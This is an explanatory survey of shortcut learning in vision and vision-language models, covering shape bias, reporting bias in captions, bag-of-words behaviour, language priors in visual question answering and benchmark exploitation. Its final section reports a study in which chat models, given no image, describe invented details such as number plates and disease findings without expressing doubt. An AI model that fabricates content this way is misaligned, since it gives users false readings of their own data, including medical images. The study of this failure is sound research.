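Zero means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Suppose a person and a model classify the same 100 images:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 76 | 14 |
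| Person wrong | 4 | 6 |

The person is right on 90 images and the model on 80, so $c_{\text{exp}}=0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. They are both right or both wrong on 82 images, which gives

$$\kappa=\frac{0.82-0.74}{1-0.74}\approx0.31.$$

The correction for chance matters most when accuracy is high. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of images even if they never get the same image wrong, and in that case $\kappa$ is about −0.05. Kappa also can't reach 1 when accuracies differ. If the model in the example had failed on all ten images that the person got wrong, $\kappa$ would be only 0.62.

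Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues included error consistency in a public benchmark for comparing models with people in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). According to Gavrikov and colleagues' summary of the results, CLIP training increased the shape bias of vision transformers but not of convolutional networks. The models' errors still differed greatly from people's. On *LAION-C*, a 2025 benchmark of distorted images for web-trained models, error consistency between models and people was still only 0.15 to 0.45, in line with the earlier work.

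Gavrikov and colleagues extended the comparison to chat models, their encoders and ten human observers, counting an answer as right only if it named the shape. The chat models were highly consistent with one another, and their consistency with their own encoders, measured by $\kappa$, ranged from 0.51 to 0.79. They infer that at least 20% of a chat model's decisions differ from its encoder's, but $\kappa$ doesn't measure the share of decisions that match. If a chat model and its encoder each name the shape about half the time, a $\kappa$ of 0.79 means they agree on roughly 89% of images.

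In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned Imagen, a text-to-image model, into a classifier. Across 17 datasets, its errors matched people's better than those of any earlier model, though people still agreed with one another considerably more. On the cue-conflict images, ordinary classifiers made errors similar to each other's, while the generative models' errors were closer to people's.

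Imagen and CLIP both learned from images paired with text, but they used the pairs differently. Imagen's shape bias may come largely from learning to remove noise, since training an ordinary ImageNet ResNet on images with similar noise also raises the ResNet's shape bias considerably.

### Criticism of the cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute both halves of the 2018 finding. They point out that the "texture" in these images also includes colour and fragments of outline, so a network that follows it may be using more than texture. They also suggest that the experiment nudged people towards shape, because participants answered by choosing among silhouette icons.

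Shape bias also doesn't measure how many images a model gets right. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that a model can score highly by naming the shape on a few images and giving nonsense answers on the rest. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that both have a shape bias of 80%, though one names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2%, while the other names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%. The result for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 still holds, because it named the shape on half of all images, compared with 15% for the ImageNet ResNet-50.

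Kim and colleagues also tested how recognisable the cues are by having 88 participants classify images from the old test and from a new one of their own. In the old test, agreement among participants, where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. Limiting the possible answers also distorts the results. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the shape on 20% of images on average when they could choose only among the test's own classes, but on 4% when they could choose any ImageNet class.

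The new test, REFINED-BIAS, uses separate images for shape and texture. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. For each image, Kim and colleagues record the rank $r$ the model gives the correct class among all its classes. They then average $1/r$ separately over the shape images and the texture images. The model's shape preference is the shape average divided by the sum of the two averages.

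On this measure, an ImageNet ResNet-50 has almost no preference (0.49 for texture, compared with 0.77 on the old test). Three OpenCLIP models significantly preferred shape, but only one of them showed a significant preference on the old test. Kim and colleagues classified with linear probes trained on ImageNet labels. Fine-tuning on those labels pushes CLIP towards texture, so the probes may have hidden some of the shape preference on the old test.

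REFINED-BIAS never puts shape and texture in conflict, so it measures how well a model recognises each one alone. A model could recognise both and still follow texture whenever they conflict. Kim and colleagues also validated the test partly by checking that it gave higher scores to training methods they expected to promote shape, which makes the test harder to use as independent evidence about those methods.

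### Shape bias and other shortcuts

Even a perfect measure of shape bias would cover only one shortcut. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels has a shape bias of about 60%, yet the handwritten notes in Westerhoff and colleagues' photographs usually fool it. A preference for shape does not protect a model from written words or from background objects, such as the fire hydrant beside a car in UrbanCars, because letters and objects have shapes too.

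CLIP has a stronger shape bias but no general advantage on images with unusual backgrounds. Tu and colleagues used ImageNet-X, which annotates ImageNet's validation images with what makes each one unusual, to compare models of equal overall accuracy. CLIP models did better than others on images with unusual shape or texture, about the same on unusual backgrounds, and worse on unusual poses or partly visible objects.

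The cue-conflict score may partly measure reliance on the background. Style transfer covers the whole picture, so a cat image given an elephant's texture has elephant skin in the background as well as on the cat. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) removed the texture around the object but left the object unchanged, and the models' shape-bias scores rose.

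## What captions leave out

Someone who captions a photograph of bananas usually writes "bananas" and not "yellow bananas", because readers know what colour bananas are. Language-supervised models learn from captions like this, so the text gives them little direct evidence about anything writers find too obvious to mention. Missing words can also create shortcuts. If matching captions to images almost never depends on which object is on the left, a model can match them using the nouns alone.

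### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is the gap between what is true and what people bother to say. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) describes it as a problem for programs that learn general knowledge by counting statements in text. One such program, KNEXT, extracted 934,721 instances of the claim that a person may have eyes, but only 1,568 of the claim that a person may have a spleen. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times, so a program that judged how common events are from these counts would conclude that murder is more common than breathing.

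Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) applied the term "reporting bias" to images in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, although earlier vision research had looked at objects that descriptions omit. They used COCO, a set of everyday photographs with captions written by paid annotators and separate labels for the objects shown. Captions mentioned the most neglected kind of object only about half as often as it appeared. Many of the unmentioned objects were small, but annotators also left things out for other reasons. The paper's example captions call a Vespa scooter yellow but don't give the colour of a bunch of bananas.

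Their remedy was to train an image classifier in two parts. For a word such as "yellow", let $z$ be 1 if the image shows it and $y$ be 1 if the caption mentions it. The probability of a mention in image $I$ is then

$$h(y\mid I)=\sum_{z\in\{0,1\}} r(y\mid z,I)\,v(z\mid I),$$

where $v$ estimates what is in the image and $r$ estimates whether people would mention it. Suppose the network is 95% sure that the bananas are yellow, and captions mention the colour of yellow bananas one time in ten. If they never mention it for bananas of another colour, the probability of a mention is 9.5%. An ordinary classifier trained on the captions would learn only the 9.5%, and would treat most bananas as not yellow. With VGG16, a standard network, the split raised mean average precision at predicting the words in the captions from 34.0 to 36.3.

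CLIP's training makes no such split, so its similarity scores mix up whether a caption is true and whether anyone would write it.

### Why people omit the obvious

The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that speakers cooperate by following unstated rules, or maxims. The maxim of quantity is to say as much as the listener needs and no more. Other maxims are to say only what you have evidence for, to be relevant, and to be brief and clear. Gordon and Van Durme add that people prefer to write about what interests others, whether or not it is common.

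Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, used these maxims to predict four kinds of information that captions would lack:

- **Position.** "A cat and a dog" is enough for most readers. "A cat left of a dog" gives a detail nobody asked for, and leaves open whether it means the viewer's left or the dog's.
- **Number.** "A group of cats" takes less effort than counting six of them, and few readers need the exact figure.
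- **Absence.** Nobody writes "there are no parrots" under a picture of a cat and a dog.
- **Time.** That a thrown ball will come down afterwards is too obvious to write, and what happens next in other scenes is often unknown.

All of these depend on the question the caption is meant to answer. A writer who knows the cat is newly adopted has a reason to say where it is sitting. People rarely write alt text for web pages with such a question in mind.

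### How rare the words are

Kamath and colleagues tested the prediction on the training data of three openly documented models, OpenCLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and the more recent chat model Molmo. They searched the text for keywords, such as "left of" and "under" for position, "before" and "after" for time, the numbers two to ten, and "not". Since a search for "under" also finds "jeans under $25", they checked 100 matches by hand for each kind of information in each dataset and scaled the counts down accordingly. The table gives the estimated percentage of texts that actually contain each kind of information, with the raw keyword percentage in brackets.

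| Data | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1 (0.3) | 1.7 (8.8) | 0.1 (0.8) | 0.2 (0.9) |
| COCO | 3.7 (3.7) | 10.4 (10.8) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7 (5.8) | 6.0 (12.4) | 1.4 (5.2) | 0.6 (1.7) |
| Molmo training data | 2.2 (3.3) | 16.8 (28.8) | 3.2 (6.0) | 0.3 (2.9) |

By comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions. The estimates are rough, because each is based on 100 examples and a short keyword list. The list omits "on", for instance, because the word mostly appears in phrases like "on sale". But the list would have to miss most of the spatial language in LAION to change the conclusion.

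Even 0.1% of LAION-2B is about two million captions, far more than the whole of COCO, so rarity alone doesn't explain why a model would fail to learn the words. Kamath and colleagues give two further reasons. Words for position and time are harder to learn than colours. Black shoes and a black horse have roughly the same colour, but a scene "before a game" looks nothing like one "before an exam". These words also usually come after the caption's most conspicuous content, which is often enough to identify the image.

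### Four tests and a scaling curve

To see whether models learn these skills anyway, Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing benchmarks so that a model must choose the right description of an image. The spatial test has 412 photographs of two household objects, one on, under, left of or right of the other. The counting test has 507 images with two to ten objects. The negation test has 800 cropped objects with four captions each, such as "a photo of a cup that is not red", only one of them true. The temporal test has 200 images that show the moment before or after some event. The table gives the accuracy of selected models in percent.

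| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

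People get essentially everything right. The models trained on open data are 54 points behind them on average, with the six OpenCLIP models about 64 points behind and the four chat models about 40.

OpenCLIP models score worse than guessing on negation because they ignore the word "not". Three of the four captions negate an attribute the object has, so a model that ignores "not" ranks one of those three highest. It picks the correct caption only when it fails to recognise the attributes.

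OpenCLIP does best at counting, the most common of the four skills in LAION. However, the images used to test counting come from LAION, so the models may have seen them in training.

Kamath and colleagues then evaluated 32 OpenCLIP models trained on 80 million to two billion pairs. More data and larger models steeply reduce errors on ImageNet, but they made no difference on the spatial and temporal tests. The error stayed at about 87% on negation, and it fell so slowly on counting that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation. The paper calls this proof that scale can't solve the problem, which is too strong, since it also acknowledges that such trends could break at much larger scales. The curves do show that more captions of the same kind barely help. The closed models in the table, all from 2024, did much better, but their developers haven't published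 enough about the training data to show why.

Captions in other languages might fill the gaps if different cultures leave out different things. The team tested an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 whose training data included non-English captions translated into English. It did worse than the English-only model on position (27.4%), number (23.3%) and time (51.5%), and slightly better on negation (15.5%). They conclude that speakers of all languages omit this information. That may well be true, but they didn't count keywords in the translated captions, and both models score close to chance on the spatial and temporal tests, so small differences there mean little.

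### From omission to shortcut

The contrastive loss shows why a model can skip these words. Suppose that the nouns alone put an image's own caption 0.15 ahead in cosine similarity of each of the 32,767 others in the batch. At a scale of 100, the image's loss is

$$\log\left(1+32{,}767\,e^{-15}\right)\approx 0.01,$$

so learning anything about word order could reduce it by at most 0.01. Now add one more caption to the batch, with the same words but the two nouns swapped. A model that ignores order gives both captions the same similarity, and the loss jumps to $\log(2+32{,}767\,e^{-15})\approx 0.70$. Ordinary web data almost never supplies that extra caption.

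*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models take this shortcut, treating a caption as an unordered collection of words. Its benchmark, ARO, has more than 50,000 cases. In one part, the model chooses between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In another, the captions differ only in which adjective goes with which noun, so a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door. CLIP's ViT-B/32 got 63% of the first kind right and 62% of the second, compared with 50% for guessing. BLIP, which processes images and text jointly in part of its network, reached 88% on the second kind, but gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

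They also shuffled the words in each COCO caption and had the models find the right caption for each image. BLIP's top choice was correct for 81.4% of images with normal captions and 69.0% with shuffled ones. CLIP fell from 50.3% to 34.1%. The paper calls such losses marginal, but CLIP lost a third of its correct answers, so word order, or at least familiar phrasing, affects its performance. It is still striking that shuffled captions worked as well as they did.

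*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues that CLIP shows bag-of-words behaviour when it compares an image with a text, but not within either one alone. If so, the embeddings may contain information that the similarity score does not use about which attribute belongs to which object.

### Purple lemons

Colour questions show what a model does when it treats both image and text as collections of concepts. Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, put photographs of two fruits or vegetables side by side and had CLIP complete the sentence "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with one of five colours. With a single object in the picture, CLIP was right 92.9% of the time. With two, it was right 1.1% of the time, and 93.2% of the time it gave the colour of the other object. Shown a lemon and an aubergine, it called the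 lemon purple. (A figure caption in the paper puts the share of swapped colours at 80%.)

Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias. The word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and its yellow colour, which leaves the aubergine unexplained, and "purple" is the available word that fits it best. Two axes are enough for an illustration, one for lemons and one for aubergines. Let the image be $(1,1)$, let "lemon" be $(1,0)$, and let "yellow" and "purple" contribute $(0.6,0)$ and $(0,0.6)$. The cosine similarity of the image is

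$$\frac{1.6}{1.6\sqrt2}\approx0.71\ \text{ with "yellow lemon"},\qquad \frac{1.6}{\sqrt{1.36}\,\sqrt2}\approx0.97\ \text{ with "purple lemon"}.$$

The explanation requires a strong link between the colour and the object, so the team removed that link by generating pictures of, for example, red lemons and green aubergines. CLIP then chose the correct object's colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time. It detected both colours but could not reliably match them to the objects.

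The bias also appears on VQA-v2, a standard set of questions about photographs, where about half of 100 mistakes that CLIP made on colour questions fitted the pattern. Adding a layer that processes image and text together and training it on VQA-v2 reduced the swaps but didn't teach the model to tie colours to objects. On the unnaturally coloured pictures, the trained model's accuracy fell to 21.6%, and it mostly named colours that weren't in the picture. The training had apparently taught it to answer with the colours objects usually have, which is close to answering without the image.

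### Numbers

The nouns in a caption also leave number unspecified. In *Can CLIP Count Stars?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the embeddings of 25 number words with those of "fewer" and "more" in nine of OpenAI's CLIP models. The similarities didn't rise or fall steadily with the number, and "zero" was closest to both words. Pictures with different numbers of circles had nearly the same embedding. This is weak evidence on its own, because bare words and circles are unlike ordinary captions and photographs, and "fewer" doesn't refer to a fixed quantity. OpenCLIP's 43 to 64% on the counting test suggests such models learn something about numbers. According to Kamath and colleagues, they count small groups better than large ones, and captions likewise tend to switch from exact numbers to "several" or "a group of" as the number grows.

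### Is the training task too easy?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues blame the objective more than the captions. Many captions do contain word order and relations, but a model can find the right one in a batch without them. Their remedy is to make the task harder with hard negatives, wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 on COCO and added a second caption for each image with two phrases swapped, so that the model compared $N$ images with $2N$ captions. They also added similar-looking images to each batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, improved on every part of ARO with little loss on standard tasks:

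| Test (accuracy from guessing) | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between objects (50%) | 63 | 81 |
| Attributes of objects (50%) | 62 | 71 |
| Original against reordered COCO captions (20%) | 46 | 86 |
| Original against reordered Flickr30k captions (20%) | 59 | 91 |

These gains may overstate what the model learned about images. A scrambled caption is usually bad English, and a caption about grass eating a horse is implausible, so a model can learn to reject either without using the image. *SugarCrepe* (2023) calls such benchmarks "hackable" and offers replacements with more plausible wrong captions. In a comparison of 100 examples with swapped words, a human rater judged its captions more sensible than those of ARO and a similar benchmark, CREPE, by a margin of 68 percentage points. The smallest gain in the table is on attributes, where the wrong caption is often as grammatical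 as the right one.

COCO's captions also contain more spatial language than LAION's (3.7% versus 0.1%), so fine-tuning on them changes the data as well as the task. The figures above compare NegCLIP with the original CLIP and therefore include both effects.

Yamada and colleagues also found evidence that the training objective matters. Colour swaps were most common in models that compare image and text embeddings contrastively and least common in OFA, which learns only by generating text and gave the right colour for 85.5% of the two-object pictures. OFA also differs from CLIP in architecture and training data, so the objective may not explain the whole difference. Contrastive training may not account for every failure, since LLaVA-1.5 also learned by generating text and barely beats guessing on negation. However, its image features come from CLIP, which was trained contrastively.

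The two explanations are compatible. If captions rarely mention position, the loss rarely rewards a model for representing it, and when they do mention it, the nouns alone are usually enough to identify the image. Hard negatives address only the second problem, because swapping words in a caption can't teach a model about a relation that the caption never stated.

### Rare concepts

Some concepts are missing from captions because they are rare in general. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters for 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, using ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. For each concept, they counted the training pairs in which the caption mentioned it and an image-tagging model detected it in the picture. An object that is often photographed but seldom named therefore counts as rare.

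Zero-shot accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of this count, $\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10} f$, where $f$ is the number of matching pairs. Each tenfold increase in $f$ therefore brings the same gain. If $b$ were 5 points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples would take 9,000 new pairs, and the next 5 points would take 90,000. The trend held when the team removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million, and when models were trained only on synthetic data, so near-duplicates of the test images are an unlikely cause. Rare concepts could still be harder for other reasons, for example because many are species or aircraft types that closely resemble one another.

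If the trend applied to spatial language, LAION-2B would need to grow about 32-fold to contain as many spatial captions as it now has captions with "black". Kamath and colleagues' flat curve for the spatial test suggests that even this might not be enough. Writing better captions for existing images is an easier way to raise the count.

### Asking for what is missing

Kamath and colleagues tested whether people will write down this information when asked. They gave crowd workers the same 100 COCO photographs with one of four sets of instructions and counted the captions that used each kind of information.

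| Instructions | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (used for Molmo) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Written for the study | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The instructions for LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo ask for counts and positions, but only the study's own instructions ask for position, number, absence and time. COCO's tell annotators not to describe the past or future. When captions had to be at least 50 words long, they mentioned position and number about twice as often, but none of the 50 captions mentioned absence or time. The information is evidently easy to put into words, which supports reporting bias as the reason captions omit it.

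The team lacked the resources to train a new model on such captions, so they instead fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 13B on about 26,000 examples. Of these, 39% involved counting, the same share their instructions had produced. Accuracy on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary LLaVA data gave 50.7%, or about 19 fewer correct images out of 507. The counting examples came from an existing question set, so the experiment tests the effect of the amount of counting data, not of the new captions.

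Recaptioning, in which a model writes new captions for existing images, avoids the cost of human annotators. It can add counts and positions that alt text lacks, and replace parrot captions with descriptions of the picture. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text, under instructions that ask for object counts and relative positions. In that training data, 12.4% of texts contain a number word, compared with 10.8% in COCO, but only 6.0% use it correctly to count something visible, compared with 10.4% in COCO. Kamath and colleagues found that many of the remaining cases were errors, such as a wrong count or "left of" where the object is on the right.

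Language models learned from text that people wrote, so their captions tend to leave out the same details people do unless the models are told to include them. A model that confuses left and right will write captions with that mistake, and the next model trained on those captions will learn it.

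## Language priors and answers given without the image

A model that has learned what colour bananas usually are can answer a question about a particular banana's colour without using the photograph. A language prior is the answer that a question's wording favours before the model uses the image. Unlike backgrounds and written words, which are in the picture and can be painted over, a language prior comes from the question and the model's training, so researchers look for it by removing, swapping or altering the image.

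### How a prior outweighs the image

Suppose the question "What colour is the banana?" makes yellow nine times as likely as green, and that what the model extracts from the photograph is three times as likely for a green banana as for a yellow one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

$$\frac{p(\text{yellow}\mid I,Q)}{p(\text{green}\mid I,Q)}=\frac{p(\text{yellow}\mid Q)}{p(\text{green}\mid Q)}\times\frac{p(I\mid\text{yellow},Q)}{p(I\mid\text{green},Q)}=9\times\frac{1}{3}=3,$$

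where $I$ is the image and $Q$ the question. The model answers "yellow" with a probability of 75%, although the image favoured green.

Relying on a prior is reasonable when the image is unclear. If nine in ten bananas that people ask about are yellow and a blurry photograph favors green by only 3 to 1, "yellow" is still the best answer. Errors arise when the prior doesn't fit the situation. In a warehouse where nine in ten bananas are green, the same photograph should give odds of 27 to 1 for green. Errors also arise when the model extracts too little from a clear picture. A person looking at a green banana in good light has evidence of perhaps 1,000 to 1 for green, which outweighs any reasonable prior. Without an image, only the prior odds of 9 to 1 for yellow remain.

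### Question-only baselines

The first large dataset for visual question answering (VQA) made the problem visible. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected about 614,000 questions on 204,721 COCO photographs, with ten human answers to each question. They asked crowd workers to write questions that required the image and would stump a "smart robot". An answer earned full marks if at least three of the ten people had given it.

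They then trained models with and without the photographs, and asked people to answer with and without them too. The table gives accuracy in percent. (The people and the models answered different parts of the test data.)

| Who answered, and from what | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, question only | 40.8 | 67.6 | 25.8 | 21.2 |
| People, question and image | 83.3 | 95.8 | 83.4 | 72.7 |
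| Model, question only | 50.4 | 78.4 | 34.7 | 30.0 |
| Model, question and image | 57.8 | 80.5 | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Seeing the image raised people's accuracy by 42 points and the model's by 7. The model gained only about two points on yes/no and number questions. The question-only model also scored higher than people who had not seen the image. General knowledge can't explain this, since people have more of it. The model had learned which answers are common in this dataset.

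Some of those regularities arose because the workers were looking at the photograph when they wrote the questions, so they mostly asked whether there was a clock tower when there was one. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy. "Tennis" was right for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many".

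### Pairing each question with two images

Goyal and colleagues balanced the VQA dataset question by question, because a model can still link particular wordings to particular answers when "yes" and "no" are equally common overall. For each question, they showed workers the 24 photographs most similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new people then answered the question for the new photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

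A question-only model trained on the old data scored 48.2% on the old test questions and 41.4% on the balanced ones. MCB, which won the 2016 VQA challenge, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. Training MCB on the balanced data, which is about twice as large, raised its score on the balanced questions to 59.1%.

The pairs also allow a more direct test, since people answered the question differently for the two images in each pair. Another leading model, HieCoAtt, gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in 13.5%. After training on a balanced set the same size as the original, it gave the same answer in 49.4% of pairs and got both right in 17.7%.

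Balancing the dataset was least effective for questions with the strongest language priors. For 22% of the questions, workers could not find a photograph among the 24 candidates that changed the answer. Sometimes the object was so small that similar pictures didn't include it. Other times the alternative was too rare, such as a banana that wasn't yellow.

### Changing the answers at test time

VQA v2 still had the same common answers in training and testing, so a learned prior still helped. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed that help by reorganising the same data into VQA-CP, for "changing priors":

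1. Merge the training and validation questions, and group those that share both their first few words and their answer. All "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" form one group.
2. Put each whole group either in the training set or in the test set, never in both, with about a third of the data in the test set.
3. Choose the groups so that the words in the test questions and answers also occur in training.

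If "white" is the usual colour in training, it is not the answer to that type of question in the test. On the version built from VQA v2, the question-only model's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 16.0%. SAN, a widely used model that attends to parts of the image, fell from 52.0% to 25.0%, and MCB fell from 59.7% to 36.3%. On yes/no questions SAN scored 38.4%, which is worse than random guessing.

These drops show that the models relied on the prior, but the test is deliberately hard. Even a model that weighed prior and evidence perfectly would lose accuracy, because the training data give it a prior that is wrong for the test set. VQA-CP measures whether a model's visual evidence is strong enough to overcome that prior.

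### RUBi

A natural remedy is to give a model less credit during training for answers it could have guessed. RUBi, by Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), does this with a second, temporary network that gets only the question. If $f(v,q)$ holds the main model's scores for all answers to question $q$ about image $v$, and $g(q)$ holds the output of the question-only network, the training loss uses

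$$f_{\text{RUBi}}(v,q)=f(v,q)\odot\sigma\big(g(q)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For a question about the colour of a banana, the question-only network gives a high value to "yellow" and low values to other colours.

In Cadene and colleagues' example, the photograph shows a yellow banana and the main model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.80. The mask raises this to 0.94, so the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06 and the model learns little from the example. If the banana is green, the mask favours the wrong answer and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The main model can then reduce the loss only by using the image to score "green" high enough to outweigh the mask. Cadene and colleagues discard the question-only network after training.

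On VQA-CP v2, RUBi raised accuracy from 38.5% to 47.1%. Accuracy rose by 26 points on yes/no questions and by 7 on number questions, but stayed at 43.2% on all other questions, including those about colours and objects. On VQA v2, RUBi lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 61.2%, as one would expect from a model that relies less on a helpful prior.

### Methods that exploited the test

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, explain why scores on yes/no questions improve so easily. VQA-CP is split so that answers that are common for a question type in training tend to be rare in the test set, and vice versa. A method can therefore score well by reversing the training prior, even if its designers did not intend this. The paper includes RUBi among the methods that benefit. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so most researchers had tuned their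 methods on the test questions.

To show the extent of this, Teney and colleagues tested some methods that are useless by design. One uses only the opening words of the question and draws answers at random with the training frequencies inverted. Another removes a trained model's highest-scoring answer. A third, closer to published methods, penalises the model for answering correctly when it is given a random image. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column is for questions held out from the training data, where the answers common in training are still common.

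| Method | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other | Held-out training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 64.7 |
| RUBi | 47.1 | 68.7 | 20.3 | 43.2 | – |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| Favourite answer struck out | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 30.9 |
| Random-image penalty | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 54.2 |

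Random guessing beat every published method on yes/no and number questions. The random-image penalty had the best overall score but lowered the score on questions like those in training by 10 points. Researchers usually missed this loss because they retrained on VQA v2 before checking. A smaller penalty raised the test score on "other" questions by two points and lowered the score on the held-out data by about five, which may be a real but modest improvement.

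The banana example shows the difference between ignoring the prior and reversing it. A model that ignores the prior and uses only the image gives "green" odds of 3 to 1, which is a somewhat reasonable policy on any dataset. A model that assumes the prior has flipped gives "green" odds of 27 to 1, which is right only if the data have been rearranged to reverse the prior. Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods on the "other" questions, where reversing the prior helps much less, and testing the same trained model on familiar data as well.

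### Chat models with the image removed

Chat models get their priors from much more text than a VQA dataset contains, and their benchmarks contain harder questions. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports a test of 22 language models on six such benchmarks without images. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with figures, Gemini Pro scored 42.9% without the images, the version that could see them scored 44.4%, and guessing scored 22.1%. For 57.2% of ScienceQA questions, at least six of eight strong language models answered correctly without the pictures.

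The researchers proposed two measures. Let $S_v$ be a chat model's accuracy with images, $S_{wv}$ its accuracy without them, and $S_t$ the accuracy of the plain language model it is built on. Then

$$\text{gain}=S_v-S_{wv},\qquad \text{leakage}=\max(0,\;S_{wv}-S_t).$$

The gain is how much the image improves the model's performance. The leakage is how much image-and-text training improves performance even without an image, which the paper takes as a sign that benchmark questions had slipped into the training data. The table applies the formulas to the paper's MMMU results.

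| Chat model | Language model alone | Chat model, no image | Chat model, with image | Gain | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 41.2 | 45.1 | 53.6 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 29.9 | 29.9 | 34.4 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Monkey-Chat | 19.8 | 32.4 | 37.1 | 4.7 | 12.6 |
| Sphinx-X-MoE | 25.7 | 43.6 | 44.8 | 1.2 | 17.9 |

The leakage figures are probably too high, because plain language models sometimes lose points by refusing to answer a question about a missing picture or by answering in the wrong format. With two worked examples in the prompt, scores rose from 19.8% to 30.6% for the language model behind Monkey-Chat and from 25.7% to 35.1% for the one behind Sphinx-X-MoE. Compared with these higher scores, the leakage would be about 2 points for Monkey-Chat and 8.5 for Sphinx-X-MoE.

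Their own benchmark, MMStar, keeps only questions that need the image. They discarded every question that more than two of eight language models could answer, which cut 22,401 questions to 11,607, and then chose 1,500 by hand. Without the images, language models score between 7.2% and 26.4%, against 24.6% for guessing. The filtering partly explains the low scores of the eight models used for it, but the other models do no better. GPT-4V, with high-resolution images, reached 57.1%, while LLaVA-1.5 7B got 30.3%, barely above guessing.

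In *Cambrian-1*, Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check on 23 chat models that differed only in their image encoder. Switching off vision lowered the average score by less than 5 points on MMMU, MathVista, AI2D and the ScienceQA questions with pictures. On MMVP and the perception part of MME, the models without vision did clearly worse than guessing. Benchmarks where the language prior misleads are useful here because a model can do well on them only by using the picture.

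### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often chat models point out that an image is missing when they get a question about it. The questions covered 20 categories of images, from medicine to everyday scenes, and came without any image. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants described details of the missing image, without expressing doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included extra instructions that evaluators often add, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time.

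They call this a mirage, to distinguish it from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail to an image it did receive. The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind, and it reported diseases more often than normal findings. Heart attacks and melanomas were among the diseases it reported most often. A user whose upload failed would see a reply that looked exactly like a real reading of the picture.

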